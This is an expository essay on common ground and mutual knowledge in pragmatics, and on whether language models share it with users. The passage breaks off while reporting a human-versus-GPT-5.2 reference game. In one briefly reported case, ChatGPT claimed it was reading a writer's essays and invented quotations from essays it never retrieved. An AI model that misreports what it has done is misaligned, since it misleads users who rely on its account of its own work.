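# Common ground and mutual knowledge between language models and their users

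## What common ground is and how conversation builds it

Common ground is the information that the parties to a conversation accept for its purposes and take each other to accept. It lets people leave much of what they mean unsaid. Someone who writes "the usual place at eight", for example, relies on the reader to know which place and which eight o'clock. The philosopher Paul Grice used the expression in lectures he gave in 1967, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker and the psychologist Herbert Clark shaped much of the later work. Stalnaker treats common ground as a body of information that each remark changes, while Clark studies how speakers and listeners build it. Both wrote about people, but the same questions now arise about language models, which take instructions in ordinary conversation and have to act on what their users leave unsaid. If a model misjudges what it and its user have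 agreed on and acts on that mistake, it may appear to have aims of its own.

### Shared information and mutual knowledge

Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben settle on a draft on Monday. On Thursday the company's lawyer finds a mistake in it and emails a corrected version to Ana, then separately to Ben. Ana then asks Ben to "send the client the draft". Both of them know that Thursday's version is the right one, but Ben can't tell which version Ana means, because for all he knows she hasn't seen the correction. If the lawyer had sent one email to both of them, Ben would have seen that Ana had the new version and that she could see he had it too, so he would have known which draft to send.

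Ana and Ben know the same thing about the draft in both cases. With two separate emails, they have only shared information, which means that each has it, whether or not either knows that the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) opens with a similar pair of cases, in which two men learn of a friend's visit from separate messages or from a joint one.

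The joint email gives Ana and Ben what the philosopher Stephen Schiffer called mutual knowledge in 1972. David Lewis, whose book *Convention* had appeared three years earlier, called it common knowledge. In Schiffer's definition, A and B mutually know that *p* when:

1. A knows that *p*, and B knows that *p*;
2. A knows that B knows that *p*, and B knows that A knows that *p*;
3. A knows that B knows that A knows that *p*, and B knows the same of A;

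and so on without end. (Usage has since shifted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), for one, keeps "mutual knowledge" for the first line alone. Clark follows Schiffer.)

The case for the endless list comes from examples. Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, imagine that Ann and Bob read in the early edition of a newspaper that the Roxy cinema is showing *A Day at the Races*. Bob later sees the late edition, which corrects the film to *Monkey Business*, and circles the correction in red. Ann finds the paper and recognises his circle, but Bob doesn't know she has seen it. Ann now knows which film is on, and she knows that Bob knows. If she asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, since as far as he can tell she has read only the early edition.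 Adding another line of the definition fixes this case, but each fix fails in a slightly more complicated version of the story, such as the fifth, in which Ann watches Bob in a mirror.

The examples become weaker evidence as they get longer. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, describes a parallel series in which a professor whispers to each student where she grew up, then whispers that she is telling everyone, then that she has told everyone that she is telling everyone. Readers feel that the fact never becomes public, but Lederman points out that this may be only because they doubt that real students could follow the whisper. In that case, the example shows that people lose track of nested knowledge, and some finite number of levels might be enough to make a fact public.

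### How people get there in a few seconds

If Ann had to check every line of the list before speaking, and each check took a little time, she would never speak. Yet people refer to films and drafts within seconds. Clark and Marshall call this the mutual knowledge paradox and consider two ways to resolve it.

Perhaps people check only the first few lines and assume the rest hold. That would seldom mislead them, because situations that satisfy four lines and fail the fifth are rare. But even a few steps of such reasoning are hard. In one study that Clark and Marshall cite, fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could understand a cartoon of someone thinking about someone thinking about their thoughts, while children of six to eight already refer to things successfully much of the time. Ann would also need evidence that Bob knows that she knows which film is on. The best evidence would be that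 they had looked at the correction together, and that would settle all the other lines as well.

In Clark and Marshall's preferred solution, people look for an event or a fact that supports the whole list at once. In their model case, adapted from Schiffer, Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, each looking at the candle and at the other. Ann sees that Bob is looking at the candle at the same moment as she is, and she assumes that he is paying attention and reasons as she does. So he knows there is a candle and can work out that she knows it, and she can work out that he can. Ann doesn't need to work through the rest of the list, because she could continue down it as far as she liked. Clark and Marshall adapt a general rule from Lewis. A state of affairs *G* gives two people mutual knowledge that *p* if both have reason to believe that *G* holds, *G* indicates to each that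 the other has reason to believe it too, and *G* indicates to both that *p*.

Three kinds of evidence commonly do the job of *G*:

- **Community membership.** Two people who have established that they are both psychiatrists, or both live in Palo Alto, can take for granted whatever everyone in that group knows. They must first mutually know that they both belong, and they must be right about what the group knows.
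- **Physical co-presence.** The candle on the table is the strongest case. It needs only the weak assumptions that the other person is attending and rational.
- **Linguistic co-presence.** Once Ann says "I bought a candle yesterday", she can go on to talk about "the candle". She must assume in addition that Bob understood her and will remember.

A speaker can also combine kinds of evidence. After mentioning a candle, Ann can speak of "the wick", because everyone knows that candles have wicks. The weaker the evidence, the more a speaker has to assume, and one wrong assumption is enough to make her wrong about what is common ground. Ana's request failed because, although she and her colleague had the same file, no event had put it in front of both of them.

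Researchers still dispute whether anyone ever has the whole infinite list in their head. Clark thought it obviously impossible, and his 1996 chapter *Common Ground* calls the best-known way of representing mutual knowledge psychologically impossible. Lederman finds the objection weak because he has no trouble holding another infinite set of beliefs. For every number *n* above zero, he believes that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly *n* times. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because the Santa Claus beliefs all follow obviously from one simple belief, whereas hardly anyone would readily vouch for the seventy-sixth level of "she knows that I know". Lewis's version avoids the difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he defined "common knowledge" in terms of reasons to believe, and a person can have endless reasons for beliefs they never form. People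 then form the actual beliefs only for the first few levels.

### Why confirmations never add up

Ana and Ben would never fully close the gap by writing to each other, even if Ana wrote that she had the corrected draft, Ben confirmed, Ana confirmed that she got his confirmation, and so on. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), which describes two players who must each choose between two actions, A and B. Both do best if they both choose A in the usual situation, and if they both choose B in a rarer one. A player who chooses A never loses anything, but a player who chooses B alone loses more than each could have gained if both had chosen B.

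Only the first player learns which situation holds. If it is the rare one, the two computers automatically exchange messages. Hers sends the first, the second player's confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

Now work upwards from zero. If the first player's computer has sent nothing, the situation is the usual one and she has no reason to choose anything but A. If the second player has received nothing, the usual situation is the likelier explanation, so he chooses A as well. Next, suppose the first player's computer has sent one message and received no answer. Either her message got lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that her own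 message got lost is therefore

ε / [ε + (1 − ε)ε] = 1 / (2 − ε),

which is always more than a half. With a loss rate of one in ten it is about 0.53. And if her message got lost, the second player has received nothing and will choose A. So choosing B would more likely than not leave her alone with a loss bigger than the possible gain, and she chooses A, although she knows for certain that B would be better for both. The second player, after one confirmation and then silence, faces the same sum, and so the argument climbs through every number of messages. After fifty of them both players know that the rare situation holds, and know that the other knows, dozens of levels deep. They still choose A.

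Whoever sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, and a further confirmation leaves its own sender with the same doubt. An announcement made in front of both players would have removed that doubt.

The game predicts people's behavior poorly. The economist Strzalecki treats it as a standard illustration that people do not follow this kind of induction to its end, and most people with fifty confirmations on the screen would surely choose B. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) defends the full notion of common knowledge as part of a theory of ideally rational people, and it probably belongs there. Ordinary speakers stop confirming at some point and act, so they need a sensible place to stop, which Clark's account of conversation supplies.

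### Stalnaker: a set of possibilities that talk narrows

*Common Ground* (Stalnaker 2002) keeps the endless list of conditions but starts it with acceptance. Something is common ground in a group if all the members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. To accept something is to treat it as true for some reason, perhaps only temporarily. The simplest reason is believing it, but a judge may presume innocence and a planner may assume the worst without believing either. Every condition after the first requires actual belief. Even a liar needs the listener to have the information that makes the lie intelligible.

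A speaker presupposes whatever they take to be common ground. The information can also be pictured from the other side, as the possibilities it leaves open. The context set contains every possible situation compatible with everything in the common ground, so the more two people take for granted together, the smaller it is. Say Ana and Ben both accept that the client will sign the contract, and have settled neither the day (Friday or Monday) nor the manner (in person or online). Four situations are open:

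| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| **Friday** | 1 | 2 |
| **Monday** | 3 | 4 |

Ana says, "They're signing on Friday." Her assertion is a proposal to rule out situations 3 and 4. If Ben accepts it, the context set shrinks to 1 and 2, and they can discuss whether to book a room. If he says that the client has just moved the signing to Monday, her proposal fails. Even then, it becomes common ground that she said it, because both of them heard her.

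Much of what enters the common ground is never asserted. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to the meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but they both heard the remark, so both can see that Alice takes it for granted that she has one. Bob has no reason to doubt her, since people generally know whether they have sisters, so he believes it, and it becomes part of the common ground. Lewis called this process accommodation, in which a presupposition enters the common ground because someone has spoken as if it were already there. Accommodation usually goes unnoticed, but it has limits. In a case Stalnaker borrows from the linguist Kai von Fintel, a daughter tells her father, as something she forgot to mention, that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle in a week. Her father hadn't known she was engaged. He might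 believe everything she said and still object to learning about the fiancé this way.

Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties presuppose different things. Suppose Ana says "Friday" over a crackling line and Ben hears "Monday". Ana thinks situations 1 and 2 are still open, and Ben thinks 3 and 4 are. In Stalnaker's logic, the real context set contains every situation that at least one of them leaves open, so it contains all four. Each thinks the day is settled, but nothing about the day is common ground. A context can stay defective for a long time, because each party has a consistent picture and no reason to question it. Ana and Ben are in a state of false common ground, in which one party treats something as agreed or shared when the other has not accepted it or does not know it.

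Sometimes one party does notice the mismatch. If Alice asks Bob "How old is he?" about his baby daughter, Bob can tell her that the baby is a girl. He can also let a mistake pass. If Alice mentions "the man drinking a martini" at a party and Bob knows the glass holds Perrier, he can accept her description for the moment, because the drink does not matter to what she wants to tell him about the man. Their presuppositions then match again, although the common ground now contains something Bob thinks is false. Bob can accept her description only because he can tell what she is presupposing. If she points vaguely at a group of women and says "she is the senior senator from California", he can tell that she means one of them but not which one, so he has nothing definite to accept and has to ask.

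### Clark: understanding as joint work

Stalnaker describes how Ana's remark changes the context set once Ben has understood it, but Clark also asks how either of them can tell that he has. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call the process of establishing this "grounding", a sense of the word unrelated to how words connect to the world. In one of their examples, from a corpus of recorded English conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the last word. "Have a car?" she says. "Yeah," he says, and she answers, "No." Clark and Brennan argue that he had not succeeded in asking his question until she had queried it and he had confirmed it.

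A model that Clark and Edward Schaefer published in 1989 divides each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker puts forward an utterance for the partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence that they believe they have understood it. The partner can properly complete the contribution only if they have grasped what the speaker meant. They may instead not have noticed that anyone spoke, or noticed without hearing the words, or heard the words without grasping their intended meaning.

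Acceptance can be very slight. Clark and Brennan discuss the three commonest forms of positive evidence:

- acknowledgements, such as "uh huh", "yeah" or a nod;
- a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question;
- continued attention, which a listener shows by not looking away, looking puzzled or hanging up.

This could start another regress, since "uh huh" is itself an utterance and might need its own "uh huh". The regress stops because a relevant answer shows understanding while also moving the conversation on, and because paying attention requires no words.

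How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what is at stake. They move on once they meet the grounding criterion, which is the mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Customers of British directory enquiries repeated telephone numbers back word for word more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would have made the number useless. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes a man arranging to meet a friend at a restaurant. If he will be sitting at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when the friend arrives, he needs less evidence that the friend has understood. The criterion gives people a point at which to stop confirming, which Rubinstein's players lacked. It does not guarantee certainty, and two people can set it differently. For example, a father teaching his five-year-old a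 game may keep testing the boy's understanding long after the boy is satisfied.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argue that people try to keep down the total work that both parties do, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Clark calls this the principle of least collaborative effort, and it corrects an older idea that a considerate speaker works out a perfectly clear phrase before saying it. One of their speakers, who had to identify abstract figures for a partner, described one as "the person ice skating that has two arms?" with rising intonation. He did not know whether the description would be enough, and letting his partner tell him took less work than refining it further. People correct their own slips for the same reason, since a correction by the listener usually takes an extra turn.

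How much effort it takes to show or check understanding depends on the medium. Face to face, two people share surroundings, see and hear each other, and can send signals while the other is still talking. A nod takes almost no effort and can come at exactly the right moment. In a typed exchange, an "okay" is hard to time and may interrupt the other person. In email, the writer has time to plan and revise, and the reader can reread the text, but the reader has to work out what the message is replying to, and asking about one unclear word may take another round of messages. Clark and Brennan list eleven such kinds of effort and expect people to trade them against each other. When changing speakers is difficult, people say more in each turn, and when it is difficult for the other person to make a repair, they word things more carefully beforehand. A long written instruction is therefore a rational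 response to its medium, but it gives the reader few chances along the way to show that something has gone wrong.

### A state of information or a joint activity

The two accounts overlap. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe a speaker as trying to add what she says to the information that she and her partner believe they share, which also fits Stalnaker's account. The accounts differ on what it takes to succeed. Clark and Brennan count Stalnaker's earlier work among those that assume, openly or tacitly, that a speaker may take understanding for granted unless there is some sign of trouble. They think people look for positive signs of understanding. If Ben says nothing after "They're signing on Friday", the view they attribute to Stalnaker rules out the situations in which the signing is on Monday. Clark's account also requires some sign that Ben was listening.

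The criticism is fair within limits, and Stalnaker would probably accept much of it. He calls his model highly idealised. Its speakers believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and when someone makes a remark, everyone present normally recognises that it was made. This makes the model useful for describing exactly what two people disagree about when they have misunderstood each other, but it explains little about how they could have discovered the misunderstanding in time.

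Both accounts build common ground from what people have in mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a rival family of views that builds it from commitments. When Fred tells Wilma "I'll mow the lawn" and she lets it stand, he is committed to doing it, and she can hold him to it whatever he privately intends. If she laughs it off, he has no commitment to her. On this view, an agreement requires the other person to accept it, which fits Clark's acceptance phase fairly well. According to the encyclopedia, though, a full theory will probably need beliefs as well as commitments.

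### Do speakers consult it?

Some psychologists doubt that people use common ground as readily as all this suggests. Two people each know everything in their common ground, so a speaker who chooses words that suit her listener may have consulted only her own knowledge, which happened to match the listener's. Boaz Keysar's *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997) therefore argues that to show common ground matters, an experimenter has to keep the information the same and vary only whether it is in common ground.

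In 1996 William Horton and Boaz Keysar had speakers describe figures on a screen to a partner. A second figure, useful for comparison, was visible either to both people or only to the speaker. Speakers with time to think said things like "the small circle" more often when the partner could also see the bigger one. Speakers in a hurry used such words equally often whether or not the partner could see it. Horton and Keysar concluded that people plan what to say from their own point of view, then check it against common ground if they have time. In 2000 Keysar, Dale Barr and colleagues found something similar in listeners, who, when asked for "the small candle", often looked first at a smaller candle that the speaker clearly could not see.

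Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell answered in 2003 that common ground is one constraint among several. They too tracked listeners' eyes, and an object that only the listener could see was distracting when it matched the description. But listeners were always more likely to look at the matching object that both people knew about, even in the earliest moments. On this view, listeners use the speaker's perspective from the start, along with the wording and whatever catches the eye, and a strong enough competing cue can outweigh it. The view can also explain Horton and Keysar's hurried speakers, if haste makes people give less weight to what a partner can see. However, a theory whose weights can shift in this way is harder to refute, and the results for listeners support it more clearly than those for speakers do.

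## Whether a language model can share common ground with a user

Suppose Ana uploads the client's contract to a chat assistant and spends an hour going over the payment terms with the model. Then she types, "Write the client a short email about Friday. Same tone as last time." Ben would know that the signing is on Friday, and he saw her last email. The model may have no record of either, and the first payment in the contract is also due on a Friday.

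### What each side has

The service around a language model assembles a text for the model to work from before each reply, because the model itself retains nothing of the conversation between messages. As Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) explain in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, this text contains the new message and the conversation so far, up to a limit called the context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the service drops the oldest part or replaces it with a summary. The service may also add a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs it), notes from earlier chats, and passages from files.

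| | Ana has | The model receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier chats** | Her memory of them | Nothing, or notes that the service stored |
| **This chat** | The whole exchange, if she scrolls up | Recent messages in full, older ones perhaps only in summary |
| **The contract** | The file, and what she and Ben decided about it | The text, or the passages that a search picked out |
| **Instructions** | What she typed | What she typed, plus a system prompt she may never see |
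| **Surroundings** | The client's last message, her calendar, Ben across the desk | Only what she or the service passes on |

Ana sees little of what the model receives. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, the philosopher Patrick Connolly describes a bot he set up with hidden instructions to open every conversation by asking what the user thought of the film *Tree of Life*, and never to mention that it was an AI. A user who didn't know about the instructions would have misjudged why the bot was asking.

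### Which evidence survives

Of Clark and Marshall's three kinds of evidence, linguistic co-presence applies best to a user and a model. Ana and the model have a word-for-word transcript of the past hour, which two people talking in an office would not have. If she writes "the second option", both have the list it came from. But Clark and Marshall's account also requires her to assume that her partner will remember, and she can be wrong about that without noticing. Her screen still shows the first half hour even if the service has cut it from the model's context window. Sterken and Kirkpatrick give the example of a model that recommends one fix for a technical fault and later, once that advice has left the window, recommends a conflicting one, while the user can still scroll up and read both.

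Users and language models mostly lack physical co-presence. An uploaded file is the closest equivalent to the candle on the table, since Ana knows she sent it and the model's input shows that it came from her. But while Ann could see Bob looking at the candle, Ana can judge whether the model has taken the file into account only from its replies, which can mislead her badly.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She gave ChatGPT links to her essays because she wanted help choosing which to show a literary agent. It called the first one "stunning". When she asked whether it was actually reading the pieces, it said it was reading every word and quoted lines that had supposedly stuck with it, but she had not written those lines. According to Stone and Stojnić,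 it had not retrieved any of her essays.

A relevant reply from a person is good evidence of understanding, because few people could comment fluently on an essay they had never opened. A language model can produce such comments from the surrounding conversation alone, so its reply is much weaker evidence. Assistants have become better at opening links, but users still have no direct way to see whether the model received all of a long file.

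Community membership gives Ana much better evidence of what the model knows than it gives the model of what she knows. A model's training text covers the vocabulary of nearly every trade, so she can write "force majeure" without explaining it, though she can't expect the model to know things known only in her office. Sterken and Kirkpatrick imagine a user who asks for advice about a "work conflict" without naming an industry, and gets an answer that mixes the customs of companies, universities and gig work. Similarly, if Ana hasn't told the model what she does, it can't assume she knows what others in her line of work know.

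The session therefore contains much shared information and several events that presented it to both Ana and the model. Lewis's rule also requires such an event to give each of them reason to believe something about the other. Ana plainly has such reasons, but philosophers disagree about whether a model can have any.

### Whether common ground takes beliefs

Under Stalnaker's definition, something is common ground only if each party believes that the other accepts it. Connolly sees nothing in the design of chatbots that would justify crediting them with beliefs or intentions, but notes that they still hold sensible conversations. Anyone who wants to apply Stalnaker's theory to chatbots must therefore reject one of these claims or change the theory.

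The difficulty also affects whether users can imply things to a chatbot. Connolly told a chatbot that he had been delighted when a film's credits started rolling, and its reply reflected that he hadn't liked the film. On Grice's account, a speaker implies something only if the listener can be presumed to form certain beliefs about the speaker. If the chatbot has no beliefs, Connolly implied nothing, even though the reply fitted what he would have implied to a friend.

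Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept an even stronger conclusion. They argue that words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only because of the speaker's intentions. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, which means that her intention, rather than the most likely interpretation, fixed what "bat" meant. She can have this intention without a conscious thought, as long as her concept of the animal led her to say the word.

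Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack even this. Models are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that training connects a token to bats. Readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text, as they might with an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence. On this view, the model's email to the client is not about Friday until Ana reads it that way.

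One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's supporting arguments is that a model encodes the letters of "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whatever the word means. This is true only of the vector that enters the network, because later layers change it to fit the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić describe how training pushes a model to represent "racket" differently near "tennis" than near "din", and they cite evidence that models do separate the senses of a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a network of this type has no way of knowing whether its vectors stand for words, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, but the same is true of a neuron and its signals. Their stronger point is that these models learned from text alone, without seeing a bat or needing to tell anyone about one.

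Stone and Stojnić argue that words can have meaning without the intentions that models are said to lack. They doubt that models have these intentions, because training rewards text that human raters prefer, whether or not it conveys any particular message. But someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by a slip of the tongue, and the sentence is then false even though the speaker never intended to use that word. In their view, a word keeps its ordinary meaning if the process that produced it selected an item with the right history in the language. Similarly, a chess program's output counts as a move even if the program has no intention of following the rules.

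This account can also explain Sita's case, since the word she selected was the one for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would find it harder to explain the rats. Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument, but they set aside whether the chatbot itself means what its sentences mean. If they are right, the model's email says that the signing is on Friday, and the client can rely on that or object to it. This leaves open whether the date is common ground between Ana and anyone else when she reads the draft.

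### Commitments and conduct

Perhaps common ground requires less than belief. Under Stalnaker's 1973 definition, which Stone and Stojnić quote, a speaker presupposes something if they are disposed to talk as if they took it for granted and as if they assumed that their audience recognised this. Acceptance, in his later definition, does not require belief either. A model that has seen Ana write "the signing is on Friday" might later mention "the signing" without introducing it, and point out a conflict when she proposes lunch with the client on the far side of the country that day. It would then behave very much as Ben does when he presupposes the date.

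A single sentence is not enough to show such a disposition. A bank's form letter may begin "As you know, your payment is late", but the software that filled in the name presupposes nothing about the customer. The test is whether the model keeps treating the date as settled across many different requests, and stops when Ana changes it. On this view, truncating the conversation can remove the presupposition altogether, because the behaviour disappears with the deleted text.

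Connolly mentions a related solution, which the philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel developed from an idea of David Armstrong's. They replace intentions with objectives. To intend something, a speaker must believe it is within their power, but a system can have an objective without that belief. Connolly notes that they have so far applied this only to objectives that do not refer to the listener's recognition of them. Common ground depends on that kind of recognition, so their proposal would need to be extended to objectives that do refer to it before it could help here.

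Commitments require more than steady behaviour, because other people must be able to hold the speaker to them. Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI assertion*, hold that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents who deal with it can sanction it. A model trained only to continue text does not meet the first condition. Ana can try to sanction a model by correcting it, giving a reply a bad rating or cancelling her subscription, but it is hard to say whether any of this penalises the model or only the company behind it.

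*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating the chatbot as speaking for that company leaves a gap in responsibility, and that the chatbot itself looks like the best candidate to fill it. If so, people must either widen their idea of responsibility or conclude that these machines do not really speak. The gap matters a great deal for promises, but less for most of what Ana needs from common ground, which is that she and the model work from the same date.

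### A character on the screen

In *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2023), Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer ask why people who know that a robot is a machine still greet it and answer its questions. They propose that people treat the robot as a depiction of an agent, as they treat a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. A depiction involves the raw object (such as the moulded plastic and motors), the same object seen as a depiction, and the character it depicts, whom people have to imagine. People talk to the character, but they can turn their attention back to the machine, for example when it gets stuck in a doorway.

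In the chat session, the object is text on a screen and the character is a helpful assistant. Ana can build common ground with the assistant inside the pretence, as an audience member can with a dummy that remembers her name. This doesn't require anyone to be deceived or to settle whether a network has beliefs. Mallory (2023) similarly argues that people engage in make-believe with chatbots without being confused about what they are dealing with.

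The pretence becomes a problem when a user needs to rely on an output outside it. If the assistant says that the contract needs two witnesses, Ana wants to know whether it really does. Mallory compares chatbots with scientific instruments and models, which people also approach with some imagination and still learn from. That explains well enough how an output can be worth believing, but people trust an instrument because it is reliable, and a character can be convincing about an essay that the machine never received. The dummy's audience also knows that the ventriloquist heard everything they said to the dummy, while Ana lacks that assurance about the machine.

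Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take a middle position on assertion. Drawing on how the capacity to assert develops, they argue that chatbots make proto-assertions. They reject the views that chatbot assertions are make-believe and that chatbots assert things on someone else's behalf. Common ground may also come in degrees. A small child and her father can mutually know, in Clark and Marshall's sense, that there is a candle in front of them, years before he would hold her to a promise. But anyone who claims that a model has partial common ground with a user still has to specify which of its components are present.

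### Too little context and too much

Sterken and Kirkpatrick approach the same problem as one of design. They list eleven things a system should do to be "conversationally aligned", meaning that it handles context as human conversation requires. For instance, it should recognise how each contribution changes what the parties take for granted, and signal when the context has become defective. Users should be able to ask what the system takes the context to be. It should also keep the common ground of different conversations separate while carrying useful information from one to the next.

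Those last two requirements conflict. A model that retains too little loses track of the conversation, while one that retains too much risks what Sterken and Kirkpatrick call context collapse, a term they take from studies of broadcasting and social media. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael used to speak differently to Black and white audiences, until radio and television brought the same speeches to both. In a chat, context collapse mixes different parts of one person's life. A customer who has reported a software bug and then asks about a bill may get troubleshooting steps for the bill. If Ana once told the assistant to keep an invitation silly, it could store that as her taste in emails and apply it to her message to the client.

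Sterken and Kirkpatrick also object that a prompt has to supply both a remark and its context. Two people build up shared background as they talk, but a user has to write it out beforehand. In one of their examples, a user asks for a formal email apologising to a boss, then asks to keep it casual because the two are close friends. A colleague would ask which mattered more, but Sterken and Kirkpatrick expect a model to fall back on whichever style dominated its training. They add that developers train each model to use a single manner with every user.

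Sterken and Kirkpatrick conclude that current models fall well short of human conversational partners. They lean towards thinking that the limits are insurmountable in principle, though they allow that this may be wrong. Their evidence is too thin to support that view. Their example conversations are mostly invented, the models they name include GPT-4 and Claude 3, and some of their complaints are out of date. They say that getting a sarcastic tone would take a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training), but users can now simply ask for one. Their worry about memory has held up better, because longer context windows and stored notes reduce forgetting but also give the model more to mix up. Still, people remember a great deal and rarely bring up their holidays when asking about a bill. The difference seems to lie in how people organise what they remember, which is something engineers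 can work on in models.

### What a test would have to show

Researchers can test much of this without first settling what models are. Schlangen (2025) suggests setting aside "meaning" and "understanding" and examining how well a machine's utterances work as speech acts, starting with assertion. The same approach suits common ground. If the client gets the right email, the performance has succeeded, even though Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still call it meaningless and Mallory could call it make-believe.

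A good test has to separate common ground from information that is only in the model's input. It should vary only whether the information is shared, as Keysar advises for experiments on people. Suppose a signing has moved to Monday. In one run the user mentions this, and in another only the hidden system prompt does. The model has the same fact in both runs, but in the first it can refer to "Monday's signing", while in the second it should tell the user that the date has changed. A model that treats everything in its input alike will write the same reply in both.

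If Ana asks for the same tone as last time and the input contains no earlier email, a model that tracks common ground will point out that the email is missing or request it. The model also has to distinguish proposals from what both have accepted. If it suggests a later payment date and Ana moves on to another clause, the original date still applies.

Each of these checks needs repeating after a long stretch of unrelated talk, and again after the service has summarised the conversation. The checks should also cover the model's drafts and advice, because a model might answer correctly when asked who knows about Monday and still write an email that doesn't reflect the answer.

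Common ground also requires Ana to be right about the model, even if the model passes every check. Guinzburg's conversation went wrong partly because she wrongly believed the model had received her essays. An experimenter should therefore ask users what they think the model has received and compare their answers with its actual input. This is easier than making a similar comparison between people, because the experimenter can read every word that went into the model but could never get a complete record of what Ben has seen and heard.

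## An experiment in naming baskets with human and AI partners

When Ana and Ben first discuss the contract, one of them may mention "the clause about what happens if the client pays in instalments". A few days later they will probably just say "the instalment clause". Psychologists have studied this shortening since the 1960s because the short name depends on what two people have already said to each other, and so makes their common ground visible.

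Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied shortening with a matching task that researchers have since adapted for language models. Two students sat on either side of a screen, each with a set of the same twelve cards. Each card showed a tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes, with no ordinary name. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. They did the task six times, with the same figures in a new order each time.

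Over the six rounds, the directors in eight pairs cut their descriptions from an average of 41 words per figure to 8, and from 3.7 turns of speech to about one. By the end, one director, who had at first tentatively described a person ice skating with two arms, just said "the ice skater". Pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

Directors also use fewer words towards the end of a round because the matcher has fewer cards left to choose from. In the first round, they used 4.6 fewer words with each successive card. By the sixth round, the drop was only 0.4 words per card, although the choice narrowed just as much. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had predicted this, because once a pair has settled on a name, the director no longer needs to fit the description to the remaining cards.

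In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called such agreed names conceptual pacts. A pact is temporary and belongs to the people who made it, whereas a whole language community shares a convention such as the word "dustpan". (Much of the research on language models uses "convention" for both.)

### People and GPT-5.2 match baskets

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures of baskets instead of tangrams. (LVLMs are large vision-language models, which process both images and text.) The director saw twelve baskets in a target order. The matcher saw the same twelve plus some extras, so that the matcher could not find the last basket by elimination. The paper reports four extras in one place and six in another. Partners typed freely to each other and kept their roles for four rounds, with the same twelve baskets in a new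 order each time.

Either a person or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each role, so there were four combinations, with 89 pairs in total. The human participants knew their partner might be an AI, but not whether it was. Accuracy is the share of the twelve baskets that the matcher put in the right position. Description length is the number of content words (leaving out words like "the" and "with") that the director used for all twelve.

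| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over four rounds | Words exchanged per round | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human and human** | 32 | About 80%, rising to over 90% | Roughly 450 at first, falling by about 75 a round | Short, falling by about 37 words a round |
| **AI and AI** | 18 | 92%, 90%, 84%, 77% | 1,355 to 1,422, with no fall | 420 to 446 words, with no fall |
| **Human and AI** | 22 | Lowest of the four at first, with no improvement | Highest of the four, with no reliable fall | About 100 words more than human pairs, falling by 32 a round |
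| **AI and human** | 17 | 85%, then falling by about 15 points a round | About twice as many as human pairs at first, with no reliable fall | Long at first, shorter from the second round, then level |

Only the human pairs became more accurate. By the third round, one pair was calling a basket the "scary rodent". Another pair referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which identifies the basket only because both people remember the conversation.

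The AI pairs were more accurate than the human pairs at first, but their descriptions stayed long. One AI director described a basket in the first round as "a rectangular picnic-style wicker basket with a hinged lid". In the fourth round, the description was still "a boxy rectangular picnic basket with a hinged lid", followed by which way the lid opened, a mention of the tall handle and a reminder that no other basket had such a lid. AI matchers typically repeated the whole description back and often asked for confirmation.

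When a person directed an AI, the person did most of the adapting. One director picked up the AI's phrase "little feet" for a basket shaped like a rabbit, and by the fourth round wrote "9 is the front facing rabbit with feet". The AI replied, "Confirmed basket 9 as the front-facing rabbit with red eyes and little feet." The director had mentioned the red eyes in earlier messages but had just dropped that detail.

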